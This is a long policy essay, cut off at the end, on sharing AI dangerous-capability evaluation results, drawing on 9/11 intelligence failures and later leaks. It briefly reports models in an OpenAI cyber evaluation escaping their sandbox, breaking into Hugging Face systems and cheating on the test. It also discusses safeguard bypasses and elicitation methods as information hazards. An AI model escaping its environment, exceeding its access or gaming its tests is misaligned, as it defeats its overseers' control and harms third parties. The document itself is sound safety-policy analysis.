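# Need to know versus need to share for dangerous AI capability evaluation results

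## What dangerous capability evaluations find and who might need the results

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can help someone cause serious harm, for instance by making a pathogen or breaking into a computer network. Developers run these evaluations before releasing a model, and government institutes and independent research groups also run them. Many developers tie the results to a written safety policy, under which a model that crosses a set threshold gets stronger safeguards or a narrower release. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, counted twelve developers with such policies by April 2026. That spring Anthropic, a leading US developer, kept its Mythos model from general release because of what it could do in cyber attacks.

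The same details can help people prevent harm or cause it. Suppose testers find a line of questioning that gets a model to correct a beginner's mistakes in growing a virus. The developer needs the finding to build a filter, and companies that sell synthetic DNA might want it to learn which orders to check more closely. A person trying to grow the virus could also use it. Somebody therefore has to decide who sees the finding and how much of it they see.

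### Benchmarks, red teams and uplift studies

The cheapest kind of evaluation is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that a model works through with no person involved, producing a score. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, consists of 322 questions by PhD-level virologists about practical virology lab work, and Cybench tests hacking with a set of security tasks. Anyone who has a benchmark can rerun it on new models. But a score doesn't show whether a beginner would know what to ask or could follow the answer.

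In expert red-teaming, specialists act as attackers and try to get dangerous help from the model. They produce a written judgement, supported by transcripts of the sessions. Zhang reports that Anthropic's red-teamers judged that Claude Opus 4.6 speeds up research but doesn't produce truly new insights. Such judgements depend a good deal on which experts took part and what resources they had.

An uplift study measures how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with the other tools they already have, which comes closest to what people worry about. Evaluators give some participants the model and others a search engine, then compare the two groups. RAND, a US research organisation, ran an early version in which 15 teams planned a biological attack, some with a language model and some without. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) report in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework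 for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* that the plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64), though the models dated from the summer of 2023.

Cyber evaluators have less need for human participants, because the whole attack happens on computers and a model can attempt it from start to finish in a test network. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from a Washington think tank, cites a finding by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) that the length of cyber tasks models can complete on their own has been doubling every few months. Cyber tests can also produce working attacks on real software, which the software's owner needs to hear about at once. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its internal cyber evaluations had escaped their isolated test environment through a previously unknown software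 flaw. They then broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. With biological findings, there is rarely a single owner who can fix the problem, and remedies such as screening DNA orders or preparing vaccines take longer and involve many more people.

### A trial in a real laboratory

The most informative public uplift study in biology is a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spent four hours each weekday in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, trying to teach themselves five procedures that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 77 people chosen at random had the internet and the leading models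 of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group the procedures or told them which reagents to pick from the inventory, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group had made them.

The main measure was whether people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three.

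The trial makes a very large benefit from models unlikely, at least for the models and beginners it tested, but leaves a modest one possible. The team had planned for completion rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. So few participants finished that the trial had roughly a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the team monitored, and 68.8% of it succeeded at cell culture against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. When the researchers pooled all five tasks after the fact, they estimated that models raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. The models are now well over a year old, and the paper warns against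 treating its result as a worst case.

Hong and colleagues published the trial's design, pass marks, completion rates for each step, pre-registration, statistical plan and analysis code. An advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security had first assessed the risks of publishing and authorised it. One member represented the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), the industry body through which leading US AI companies share safety information. The FMF had helped to pay for the trial. The team recorded participants' chat logs throughout, but the paper does not list them among the available materials. The team could probably publish this much because it had picked harmless stand-ins, with a non-pathogenic virus and tasks that deliberately did not join up into a single recipe.

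By contrast, researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) that access to models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. Both results can be right. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports on a small pilot, distinguishes uplift in knowledge from uplift in what an unskilled person can do in the lab, and describes a large gap between explaining a dangerous design and carrying it out.

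Other studies had limited or inconclusive results. At Amazon, Gupta and colleagues asked people with a little college science to plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons on paper, with and without a model. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them, and the study confirmed a material gain over public tools only in the radiological case. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial with 20 participants that compared the developer's new model with Kimi K3, a Chinese model, as an aid to planning a biological attack. The difference was not statistically significant and one outlier strongly affected the result, yet Reflection concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". The trial was too small to support that conclusion, because it would quite likely miss a moderate effect. Reflection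 used the result as one input in assessing the risk of release.

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) advises against comparing uplift estimates across such different designs and asks evaluators to report separately for different kinds of user. An expert team with a laboratory may gain less than a beginner in relative terms and still become more dangerous. A common method is only now being developed. On 24 November 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a draft guide, SP 2400-801, in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term US agencies now use for AI. The draft comes from CAISI, NIST's AI testing centre (officially CAISSI since autumn 2026), and is open for comment until 22 February 2027. An earlier draft, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated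 Benchmark Evaluations*, covers benchmarks.

### What an evaluation file holds

The Cambridge trial and the Reflection trial have the same headline, "no significant uplift", but one tested 153 people working in a laboratory and the other tested 20 people writing plans. Someone who received only the headlines would miss this difference, which appears in the rest of the file. A full file has about seven parts.

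| Part | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Headline judgement | A sentence or two on whether the model gives dangerous help | Reflection's statement that neither model helps novices materially |
| Scores | Benchmark results, success rates, margins of error | 5.2% against 6.6% in the trial by Hong and colleagues |
| Threat model | The attacker, the harm and the route that the test assumes | A non-expert planning an attack with at least 100 casualties, in the study by Gupta and colleagues |
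| Tasks | The questions or exercises, with their pass marks | Keeping a cell culture alive through three transfers |
| Elicitation method | The prompting, tools and extra training that bring out the model's full ability | Agent software that lets a model run hacking tools |
| Transcripts | What testers typed and what the model produced | Eight weeks of chat logs, at an average of 23 prompts a day per participant |
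| Safeguard weaknesses | Ways round the model's refusals and filters | A wording that gets a blocked answer past a classifier |

Outsiders tend to underrate the threat model, which describes the attacker a developer has in mind. A score means little without it, since help that is worthless to a state laboratory may be decisive for a student. When Zhang compared the twelve developers' policies, the one from the company Magic described a cyber attacker with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing. Others wrote only "well-resourced", and at least three described no attacker.

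Readers also need to know how the testers tried to elicit a capability, because a low score can reflect poor prompting rather than the model's limits. Unfortunately, describing an effective elicitation method also shows others how to get the same help from the model.

### Who could act on a finding

The developer's own staff need the results first, because they can change the model or withhold it. Amazon, for instance, used its results in deciding on safeguards and deployment. Staff at other developers can test their own models for the same ability, which is worth doing quickly when several companies' models are similarly capable.

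Government testers, chiefly CAISI and UK AISI, can repeat a test with their own specialists and compare models across companies, which no single developer is in a position to do. Security agencies can look for signs that a known threat group is trying a method found in testing. They can also warn the organizations that run exposed systems, such as software firms and hospital networks, most of which will never read an evaluation report. CSIS argues that defenders need mechanisms for acting on the risks that evaluations identify. It cites a new US clearinghouse for software flaws as a model and says biology has no equivalent.

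Outside researchers can check the work if they have details such as the sample size, without which they couldn't see the weakness of a 20-person trial. Members of the public can judge whether a company followed its own safety policy, and can press legislators to act if it did not.

US agencies have published a similar list for a related case, in which a model under training or evaluation takes significant actions that nobody instructed. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) advises organisations to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly after such an incident. This voluntary guidance would apply to an escape like the one at OpenAI, but it does not cover the ordinary finding that a model showed a dangerous capability while doing what its testers asked.

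### Two rules and two errors

Intelligence agencies have used two opposite rules for sensitive information. Under need to know, a person gets information only if a specific duty requires it. Under need to share, everyone who might use the information well gets it unless there is a reason to withhold it. Need to share gained support in the US government after agencies failed to share what they knew before the attacks of 11 September 2001. The main difference is whether the person asking for information has to justify getting it or the person holding it has to justify refusing.

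There are two kinds of reasons to withhold results, and people often confuse them. An information hazard is the risk that true information helps someone cause harm. Obvious examples are a transcript with a corrected laboratory protocol and a prompt that defeats a filter. An attention hazard is the risk that a report draws attackers to an option they had overlooked, which can happen even if they read only the headline and it gives no instructions. For example, Amazon found that the confirmed gain was in one of four classes of weapon. That finding includes no instructions, but a reader could learn from it which class to look into. Gupta and colleagues say that the finding describes a controlled test before release and not the deployed model, which makes it somewhat less useful to an attacker.

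Secrecy also has drawbacks, including a loss of trust. Zhang writes that opacity about methods may reduce these hazards but makes it harder for independent reviewers to check an evaluation's quality or compare it with others. CSIS would have developers disclose enough about methods and limitations for auditors, without including instructions that enable misuse. This standard is hard to apply to specific documents.

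Whoever holds a finding may fail to share it with someone who could have acted on it, or may let it reach someone who misuses it. A leaked prompt or protocol is almost impossible to recall, and someone can usually be blamed for the leak. A failure to warn is harder to notice, because a software firm that never heard of a flaw does not know what it missed, and the person who kept quiet seldom has to answer for it. An official who thinks about blame will therefore lean toward withholding, whatever the real balance of harm. Reducing one of these errors does not always increase the other. A hospital preparing for an outbreak loses nothing if the evaluation transcripts stay with the developer, though an auditor without them may have to take the headline result on trust.

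## What US agencies lost by not sharing before 9/11, and what the reforms changed

### Clearances and compartments

To see classified information, US officials need a clearance, which an agency grants after investigating their background, and a need to know the information. *Intelligence Information*, a 2011 Congressional Research Service report, describes this as the government's basic approach. For the most sensitive material, agencies also use compartments, each with a closed list of people cleared for one body of information. An analyst with a top-secret clearance who isn't on the list can't read the material and may not know it exists.

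Compartments mainly protect how an agency learned something. A report that a man is flying to Malaysia may look harmless, but if he finds out that Americans knew his plans, he may work out which telephone they tapped or which friend talked. The WMD Commission (2005), appointed after US agencies wrongly reported that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, warned in *Information Sharing* that even an accidental disclosure can get agents killed or ruin a technical system that cost billions of dollars. The elicitation method in a cyber evaluation sometimes deserves similar protection, since a software company can fix a flaw without knowing which prompts led a model to find it.

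The lists also limit what one disloyal insider can give away. Very few foreign agents get through the background checks, according to the Congressional Research Service. Officials who take bribes or turn against their supervisors or a government policy are much more common, and an earlier background check does little to stop them.

The drawback of compartments is that whoever controls one has to guess who will need its contents. People outside cannot ask for information they don't know exists, which the WMD Commission described as "unknown islands of information".

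### Two men the CIA had noticed

Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi helped hijack one of the four airliners on 11 September 2001. In December 1999 the National Security Agency (NSA) had intercepted communications that revealed their travel plans and linked Mihdhar to a suspected terrorist facility in the Middle East. In early January 2000 the CIA obtained photographs of Mihdhar and other suspected members of al-Qaeda at a gathering in Kuala Lumpur. Its officers lost the trail on 8 January, when three of the men went on to Bangkok.

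By March the CIA had learned that Mihdhar had a US visa and that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles on 15 January. With this information, the FBI could have looked for both men inside the country. The State Department could have added them to TIPOFF, its watchlist of suspected terrorists, so that embassy or border officials would notice them.

The CIA Office of Inspector General's *OIG Report on CIA Accountability With Respect to the 9/11 Attacks* (2005) found that between January and March 2000 some 50 to 60 people, including some on loan from the FBI and the NSA, read at least one of six cables about the men's travel. On 5 January an FBI officer working at the CIA's Counterterrorist Center drafted a message to pass this information to the FBI. Nobody sent it, apparently because it was in the wrong format or needed editing. On the same day another officer cabled colleagues that the FBI already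 had the information. The inspectors could not establish whether it did, and they found no sign that anyone at the Center had checked.

Less than a month before the Kuala Lumpur meeting, the Center had reminded every CIA field office of its duty to add suspected terrorists to the watchlist. Nobody added Mihdhar or Hazmi until 24 August 2001.

Mihdhar went back to Yemen in June 2000, so to return to the US he would need a new visa and have to cross the border again. The CIA soon had a new reason to look for him. In October 2000, al-Qaeda bombed the USS Cole, an American destroyer, in a Yemeni port. The following January, a source who worked with both the CIA and the FBI looked at two of the Kuala Lumpur photographs and was 90 percent certain that one showed Khallad, a senior al-Qaeda figure who had helped direct the bombing.

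The 9/11 Commission, the independent panel that investigated the attacks, concluded in 2004 that the FBI's main Cole investigators did not hear of the identification until after 11 September. The FBI agent who worked with the source did not understand the source's languages, and the CIA officer, a friend, usually did not translate for the agent because their meetings had to be short. The agent received the reports that the CIA circulated to other agencies, but the identification appeared only in the CIA's internal operational reports, which he was not allowed to see.

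### The meeting in New York and the late search

In May 2001 a CIA official on loan to the FBI, whom the 9/11 Commission calls "John", went back to the old cables. He concluded that "something bad was definitely up", but he was thinking about Southeast Asia and did not try to find out whether the men were in the United States.

His review did lead to a meeting in New York on 11 June. "Jane", an FBI analyst, and "Dave", a CIA analyst, met the agents investigating the Cole bombing, and Jane showed them three of the Kuala Lumpur photographs. The agents asked why anyone had taken the pictures and where the rest were. Jane had found NSA reports that tied Mihdhar to the facility in the Middle East, which the agents would have recognised from an earlier case. A notice on the reports barred her from sharing them with criminal investigators without approval from an office in the Justice Department,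 which she had not requested.

Dave also knew about Mihdhar's visa and Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles, and that a source had placed Mihdhar with Khallad. Nobody asked him about any of this, and he didn't volunteer it. He later said that a CIA analyst was not authorised to answer FBI questions about CIA information. Jane said she had assumed he would speak up if he knew the answers. Two days after the meeting, Mihdhar received a new visa, and on 4 July he flew to New York.

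That summer John asked "Mary", an FBI analyst on loan to the CIA, to go through the Kuala Lumpur material again in her free time. On 21 August she found the cable about Hazmi's flight and understood at once what it meant. The next day immigration officials told her and Jane that Mihdhar had entered the country in July. At Mary's request the CIA had both men put on the watchlist, but they were already in the United States. On 28 August Jane sent the FBI's New York office a request to find Mihdhar, marked "Routine", which allowed 30 days for a response. The job went to one agent, who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. He checked local records and the hotel Mihdhar had named on his entry form, and on 11 September he wrote to the Los Angeles office for help.

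### What earlier sharing could have achieved

The CIA Office of Inspector General judged that earlier watchlisting could have kept Mihdhar out of the United States in July 2001. Had the CIA told the FBI and followed up properly, surveillance of the two men might also have revealed their flight training, money and accomplices. The 9/11 Commission believed that officials could have detained both men for immigration violations or as witnesses in the Cole case, and that this alone might have derailed the plot. Although the men were living under their true names, the Commission thought that a search begun in late August would have needed luck as well as skill to find them.

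Adding the men to the watchlist in early 2000 is the most convincing of these missed chances. It required no detective work and raised no legal question, and it would have put their names in front of the officials who later gave Mihdhar a visa and let him into the country. The same information was much less useful by the last week of August 2001.

Investigators disagreed about why the CIA failed to share information before 9/11. A joint inquiry by the intelligence committees of Congress argued that the CIA's efforts to protect its sources made officers reluctant to share. The CIA Office of Inspector General instead blamed overwork, unclear duties and poor management. Many CIA managers expected officers on loan from other agencies to keep their home agencies informed, but most of those officers believed that they were working for the CIA and that passing on information was somebody else's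 job. Nobody had put the arrangement in writing. The same report recommended that a board review the performance of the CIA's former director and several senior managers, which is some evidence that the inspector general did not choose this explanation to protect the agency.

The inspectors' explanation fits the events of 2000 well, because secrecy can hardly account for the silence of 50 or 60 people who had read the cables, including some from the FBI. The explanation fits 2001 less well, because an FBI agent lacked access to the reports that identified Khallad, and Dave thought he had no authority to answer questions.

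Other leads from that summer reached people who did nothing with them. In July an FBI agent in Phoenix warned headquarters that Bin Ladin might be sending students to flight schools, but no manager there saw his memo before the attacks. In August FBI agents in Minneapolis had immigration officers arrest Zacarias Moussaoui, a suspected extremist who was learning to fly a Boeing 747. The director of the CIA heard about him in a briefing titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but regarded it as an FBI case and did not raise it with anyone at the FBI or the White House. The Justice Department Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* found that the FBI lacked an effective analysis programme and was badly organised to pass intelligence on in time.

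An AI company could make the same mistake by sending an evaluation result to a government office where nobody has the job of acting on it, which would protect no one.

### The wall

The notice that stopped Jane in New York was part of a set of restrictions that officials called "the wall". Until the early 1970s the FBI spied on political figures and dissidents, often unlawfully. In response, Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 1978, under which a special court approves surveillance of foreign powers and their agents inside the United States. Judges interpreted the act to require that the "primary purpose" of the surveillance be intelligence, so that investigators could not use it to avoid the stricter rules for criminal warrants. If prosecutors seemed to be directing the surveillance, the special court could end it and a criminal court could throw out the evidence.

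In 1994 the Justice Department prosecuted Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who had spied for Moscow. Its lawyers began to worry that a judge might rule the surveillance improper because FBI agents had consulted prosecutors so often during the investigation. In July 1995 Attorney General Janet Reno issued procedures for contact between FBI intelligence investigations and the department's criminal prosecutors. The procedures required the FBI to tell prosecutors about evidence of a significant federal crime, but limited the advice prosecutors could give in return.

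The FBI shared far less than the procedures allowed. According to the 9/11 Commission, the Office of Intelligence Policy and Review, which took the FBI's surveillance requests to the special court, made itself the gatekeeper for information going to prosecutors, a role the procedures did not give it. The office threatened to stop presenting the FBI's requests if it could not control that information, and the FBI's deputy director warned agents that too much sharing could end their careers. Field agents came to believe that they could not share any intelligence with colleagues on criminal cases.

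Senior officials knew about the problem for years. In 1997 the chairman of a Justice Department working group concluded that both the FBI and the gatekeeping office were ignoring Reno's procedures. The group considered having her restate them, but saw no sense in a memo that only repeated what she had already ordered. Three government reviews between 1999 and 2001 found that the procedures still weren't working.

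In December 1999, and again in 2000 after the department admitted numerous errors in its applications, the special court barred the FBI from passing material from surveillance related to Bin Ladin to criminal investigators or prosecutors without the court's permission. The court later made everyone who saw the material sign a form acknowledging the limits, which one FBI supervisor called "a contempt letter".

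In December 1999, Reno told the NSA to restrict its reports on three people under surveillance overseas. NSA staff found it too complicated to identify those reports, so they restricted every report related to Bin Ladin, including those about Mihdhar.

In April 2004 Reno's successor, John Ashcroft, told the 9/11 Commission that two Justice Department memos from 1995 had caused the failures of summer 2001. *Legal Barriers to Information Sharing* (Grewe, 2004), a study by a senior lawyer on the Commission's staff, compared each rule with the information the New York agents had wanted.

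| Rule | What it restricted | Did it cover the information about Mihdhar? |
|---|---|---|
| Memo of March 1995 | Sharing between intelligence and criminal investigators in two specific New York matters | No |
| Procedures of July 1995 | Contact between FBI intelligence investigators and prosecutors | No. The information came from the CIA and NSA, and the people asking for it were FBI agents |
| Court orders of 1999 and 2000 | Material from particular FISA surveillance related to Bin Ladin | No. None of it came from that surveillance |
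| NSA notices from December 1999 | All NSA reports related to Bin Ladin | Yes, though Jane could have asked for permission. The CIA's information carried no such notice |

Grewe therefore rejected Ashcroft's account. The FAS (Federation of American Scientists) summary of the study quotes its conclusion that "there was no legal reason why the information could not have been shared". The 1995 memos did matter indirectly, because they contributed to officials' exaggerated beliefs about the limits on sharing. But those beliefs also drew on the court's orders, the NSA's notices and the threat to agents' careers, so the memos alone were not to blame.

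Confusion about the wall lasted until the attacks. When one of the Cole agents read Jane's request of 28 August and asked to join the search for Mihdhar, she told him that the wall kept him out and that he had to destroy his copy. He wrote back that "someday someone will die". The agents who knew most about al-Qaeda took no part in the search. In fact, the NSA had already agreed that criminal agents could have its information, and he could have searched for Mihdhar under the existing Cole case.

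### No penalty for keeping quiet

*How to Do It?*, the 9/11 Commission report's chapter on reorganising the government, traced this caution to incentives. Officials could be prosecuted, sued or disciplined at work for disclosing too much, but the Commission wrote that "there are no punishments for not sharing information." Nor did anyone have to bear the long-term costs of classifying too much.

The Commission also objected that need to know assumes somebody can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. In January 2000, for example, nobody could have known that the Cole investigators would need the photographs from Kuala Lumpur, because the attack on the Cole was still nine months away.

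The Commission proposed rewarding sharing and changing how reports were written. The author would first separate the facts from the sources and methods, then circulate the most shareable version that still made sense. (A tearline, which divides a report into a sensitive part and a part for wider use, is similar.) Readers who needed more could ask for it, and the system would grant or refuse access under set rules and record who had looked. Each agency would keep its own database but let the others search it.

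The Commission wrote, however, that complaints about "information sharing" described only symptoms of a larger problem, which was that nobody was in charge of the whole case. It wanted a National Counterterrorism Center where staff from many agencies would analyse intelligence and plan the response together. In its hypothetical example of a suspected terrorist travelling to Bangkok and Kuala Lumpur, the centre would assign work abroad to the CIA, at the borders to Homeland Security and at home to the FBI, and then track their progress. The Commission admitted that this might concentrate too much power in one place.

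Unclear responsibility explains the failure to share information in 2000 better than fear of punishment does. The CIA had an approved channel for telling the FBI about the two men, so no one would have risked punishment by using it. But no one who read the cables had been clearly assigned to do so.

### The new offices

Congress dealt with the wall first. In October 2001 the Patriot Act amended FISA so that gathering intelligence had to be only "a significant purpose" of the surveillance. The FISA court still rejected key parts of the Justice Department's new sharing rules in May 2002. The department filed the first appeal in the court's history and won it that November.

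The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 brought the larger reorganisation. It created a Director of National Intelligence, who had to ensure "maximum availability of and access to intelligence information" among the agencies, consistent with security. The director was to set common standards for security and information technology and settle conflicts between sharing information and protecting sources. Congress also established the National Counterterrorism Center within the director's office and gave it a legal right to all information about terrorist plots. The act required the president to set up an Information Sharing Environment, a framework of common rules and technology, run by a program manager, for passing terrorism information among federal, state, local and tribal authorities and private companies.

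The WMD Commission found problems with this design within months. The act gave overlapping duties to the new director, the head of the counterterrorism center and the program manager. The program manager had an essentially advisory role and no control over budgets, but might still be able to obstruct the other two. One member of the council preparing the new system called the council's first product a "plan to make a plan". Agencies had started more than 100 sharing initiatives since the attacks, with uneven results. Analysts at the center that preceded the National Counterterrorism Center had connections to dozens of networks, but legal and policy barriers still kept staff from one agency out of another's databases.

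### Managing risk

The WMD Commission argued that the government should manage the risks of leaks and missed warnings together, rather than maximise either secrecy or sharing. It accepted that limiting access would often be right, but objected to leaving the decision to the agency that had collected the information. That agency would be acutely aware of losing a source, but might never notice what others could have done with a report.

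The commission disliked even the word "sharing" because it implies that an agency owns the information it collects and can choose whether to give it to others. The commission believed the information belonged to the nation and that officials held it in trust. It wanted agencies to submit all their intelligence to the common system, with suitable controls, unless they could show that withholding something was clearly in the national interest.

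The commission traced many deadlocks to the way agencies were organised. Staff who wanted to open up networks and staff who wanted to secure them reported through separate chains of command that met only near the top. Small disputes stayed unresolved because they were never important enough to send that high, and large ones went to executives who had little time for them. Until the recent push for sharing, the security side had usually won. The commission therefore recommended making one office responsible for both goals, with a head who would have to account for failures of either kind.

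For extremely sensitive information, the commission would have kept closed lists, even naming the individuals who could open a document. It suggested a catalogue of these collections, like a library's, with a short description of each and a contact who could decide quickly on requests. An analyst could then at least find out that relevant material existed. The commission acknowledged that some descriptions would be too sensitive to circulate.

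It went much further on ordinary classified networks. It argued that people who supply information to a network cannot judge each reader's need, so users should be able to read whatever was broadly available at their level of clearance. It relied on other safeguards, such as strict identity checks, software that flagged unusual reading, and terminals that could not copy files to a disc. The leaks by Chelsea Manning, Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira later showed how much depended on whether agencies installed these safeguards.

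The commission did not explain how to weigh the two risks against each other. It proposed to measure progress by counting how many items agencies posted and how often people opened them. Such counts measure only traffic, so in early 2000 the six CIA cables, with their 50 to 60 readers, would have counted as a success.

The Iraq case also supports the commission's argument. Much of the false intelligence about Iraqi biological weapons came from one informant, codenamed Curveball. Early reports that questioned his credibility did not circulate widely among analysts, so people relied on him without knowing the reasons for doubt. Someone who receives only the headline result of an AI evaluation is in a similar position.

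### Whether sharing worked afterwards

Officials have said that the new policies helped stop several serious attacks and contributed significantly to the May 2011 operation against Osama bin Laden. The Congressional Research Service reports these claims but calls the overall results uneven. Outsiders cannot easily check the claims because the details are secret and nobody can observe what would have happened under the old rules.

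The best-documented test of the reforms went badly. On 25 December 2009 Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a Nigerian, tried to blow up an airliner bound for Detroit with a bomb in his underwear. The device failed to explode properly, and passengers and crew overpowered him. His father had warned the US embassy in Nigeria about him the month before. Separately, intelligence agencies had reports that al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen wanted to attack the United States. The National Counterterrorism Center had Abdulmutallab's name in its database of suspects, but he was not on the no-fly list.

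The White House review of January 2010 found that analysts at both the CIA and the counterterrorism center could have seen the relevant reports in this case, but nobody connected them. That finding fits the facts better than the Congressional Research Service's view of the case as a sign that serious obstacles to sharing remained. The reforms had given analysts access without making sure that someone followed up each lead.

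More sharing can even make it harder to connect related pieces of intelligence, since every analyst has more to read. The 9/11 Commission saw this beginning in 2004, when anxious officials were circulating "practically every reported threat, however dubious", even to the president.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, carried out the longest-running official assessment. It put the sharing of terrorism information on its list of high-risk problems in 2005 and removed it in 2017, after agencies had met its criteria for leadership, resources, planning, monitoring and demonstrated progress. The removal is good evidence that agencies had built a working system, twelve years after Congress ordered one, but much weaker evidence that the system produced better warnings.

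The sociologist Bridget Nolan worked as an analyst at the National Counterterrorism Center and wrote her 2013 University of Pennsylvania doctoral thesis about how people at the centre shared information. In her account, much depended on personal dealings between analysts, and secrecy and loyalty to their home agencies continued to hinder sharing after Congress had changed the formal rules. One observer at one centre cannot establish how common this was across the government, but her account includes evidence that counts of database searches miss. It also recalls the New York meeting, where Dave told the Cole investigators nothing.

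## The leaks that followed wider sharing, and the controls added

Large leaks of documents from US agencies began six years after Congress ordered the agencies to share more information. Critics blamed the sharing, but the evidence for this varies widely across the three best-known leaks.

### Manning and the shared cables

In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army private working as an intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied roughly 740,000 records and gave them to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents. About 90,000 were military reports from Afghanistan, 400,000 were reports from Iraq, and 250,000 were State Department cables, which are messages between embassies and Washington. Manning's job required wide reading about the war, but it didn't require access to cables about countries that had nothing to do with Iraq.

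All these records were on SIPRNet, the Defense Department's network for information classified as secret. *Joint Statement for the Record* (Takai and Ferguson, 2011) compares it to a classified internet. The department built it in the mid-1990s, and by 2011 it connected about 2,000 locations and between 400,000 and 500,000 users. Some sites on it required a password, but anyone on the network could search the rest.

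At a March 2011 hearing of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, published as *Information Sharing in the Era of WikiLeaks* (2012), officials explained how the cables got onto SIPRNet. Defence and intelligence officials had asked the State Department to put them there several years earlier, and had paid for it. Patrick Kennedy, the department's head of management, said that diplomats could not decide which private or lieutenant in another agency needed which cable. They left that to the receiving agency. The Defense Department did not restrict the cables by job either, so nobody decided whether an analyst in Iraq needed them.

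Thomas Ferguson, a senior Pentagon intelligence official, told the senators that "we took a risk". Commanders wanted troops to reach any database quickly and carry files between American and allied systems. Many agencies inside the United States had blocked copying to portable media for a decade or more. In Iraq the military had disabled thumb drives, but computers could still write to CDs, which Manning used. Monitoring software ran on about 40% of the department's systems in the United States and on none in the war zone, where the networks were "cobbled together". Senator Susan Collins pointed out that a 2007 law had already required audit tools. She said her credit card company could spot an odd charge almost at once, while the military had missed more than 250,000 downloads in under two months.

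Collins also cited press reports that Manning had mental health problems and had assaulted colleagues, and that supervisors had advised against sending Manning to the front. Ferguson would not discuss an open case, but he said that supervisors lacked the training to recognise such signs and that some feared a report would reflect badly on them.

Wider sharing was largely to blame for the leak of the cables, because an Army private could not have searched them before the State Department agreed to post them. The case for blaming it is much weaker for the war reports, which were the military's own records on a network older than the 9/11 reforms. An analyst in Iraq would have needed many of those reports whatever the sharing rules.

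### Snowden and the administrator's privileges

Edward Snowden, who gave journalists documents about NSA surveillance in 2013, worked for the agency in Hawaii as a contractor. He was a systems administrator there for Dell and, from March 2013, an analyst for the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) puts the number of documents he removed at about 1.5 million. He took them from the NSA's internal network and from JWICS, a top-secret network that all the intelligence agencies use. By August 2016 the press had published or cited fewer than 1,500 of them.

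The committee did not interview Snowden or his co-workers. It got their views from officials who had read reports of interviews, so its harsh account of his character deserves more caution than its account of the copying, which draws on the NSA's forensic work.

Snowden's duties as an administrator included moving large numbers of files between servers, but gave him no reason to read them. He used two ordinary download tools that the NSA kept on the network for administrators, and wrote simple scripts that fetched numbered pages one after another. Later he searched colleagues' personal drives and talked several of them into giving him their login credentials. The copying set off no alarm because his job involved bulk transfers. When a fellow administrator asked Snowden why his personal drive had grown so large, he gave an explanation that fitted his duties.

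He got the files out by exploiting a type of workstation that the office was using while it changed equipment. His new desk at Booz Allen Hamilton had no such machine, so he drove 20 minutes back to his old building after hours to continue.

The agencies had also failed to share what they knew about Snowden. When he worked for the CIA, his supervisors repeatedly counselled him about his behaviour. The NSA checked a shared database of clearances in March 2009 and found nothing against him. It did not learn of a later entry in his record that led the CIA to refuse him access to its information in 2010. Investigators who renewed his clearance in 2011 never spoke to his CIA supervisors. The House committee could not say whether the NSA would have acted differently if it had known.

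Wider sharing made some difference, since Snowden also copied pages that other agencies had posted for the whole intelligence community. But networks need administrators, so the NSA would have had to trust someone with his privileges even under a strict need-to-know rule. The committee thought a few fairly simple measures would have stopped him or greatly reduced what he took. These measures, which would not have kept analysts from reading reports, were alarms for misuse of the download tools, disabled drives on most workstations, and a second person for every transfer to portable media.

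His leak also let outsiders check the NSA. The first published story was about the agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records, which a federal appeals court held unlawful in 2015. The committee objected that the vast majority of the documents had nothing to do with privacy.

### Teixeira and the unreported warnings

Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, maintained computers for an intelligence unit on Cape Cod. In about February 2022 he began posting typed-out passages of classified information to a chat group on Discord, a social media platform. In January 2023 he began posting photographs of documents. The Washington Times (2023) puts the total at more than 40 images, mostly about the war in Ukraine. FBI agents arrested him in April 2023. He pleaded guilty in 2024 and received a 15-year sentence.

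According to the Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023), Teixeira had access to JWICS to maintain the system, which did not require reading any intelligence. On night shifts, his three-person crew mainly watched the heating and cooling equipment and answered the phones. Crew members could spend hours alone, and nobody monitored what they printed.

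His colleagues noticed him four times:

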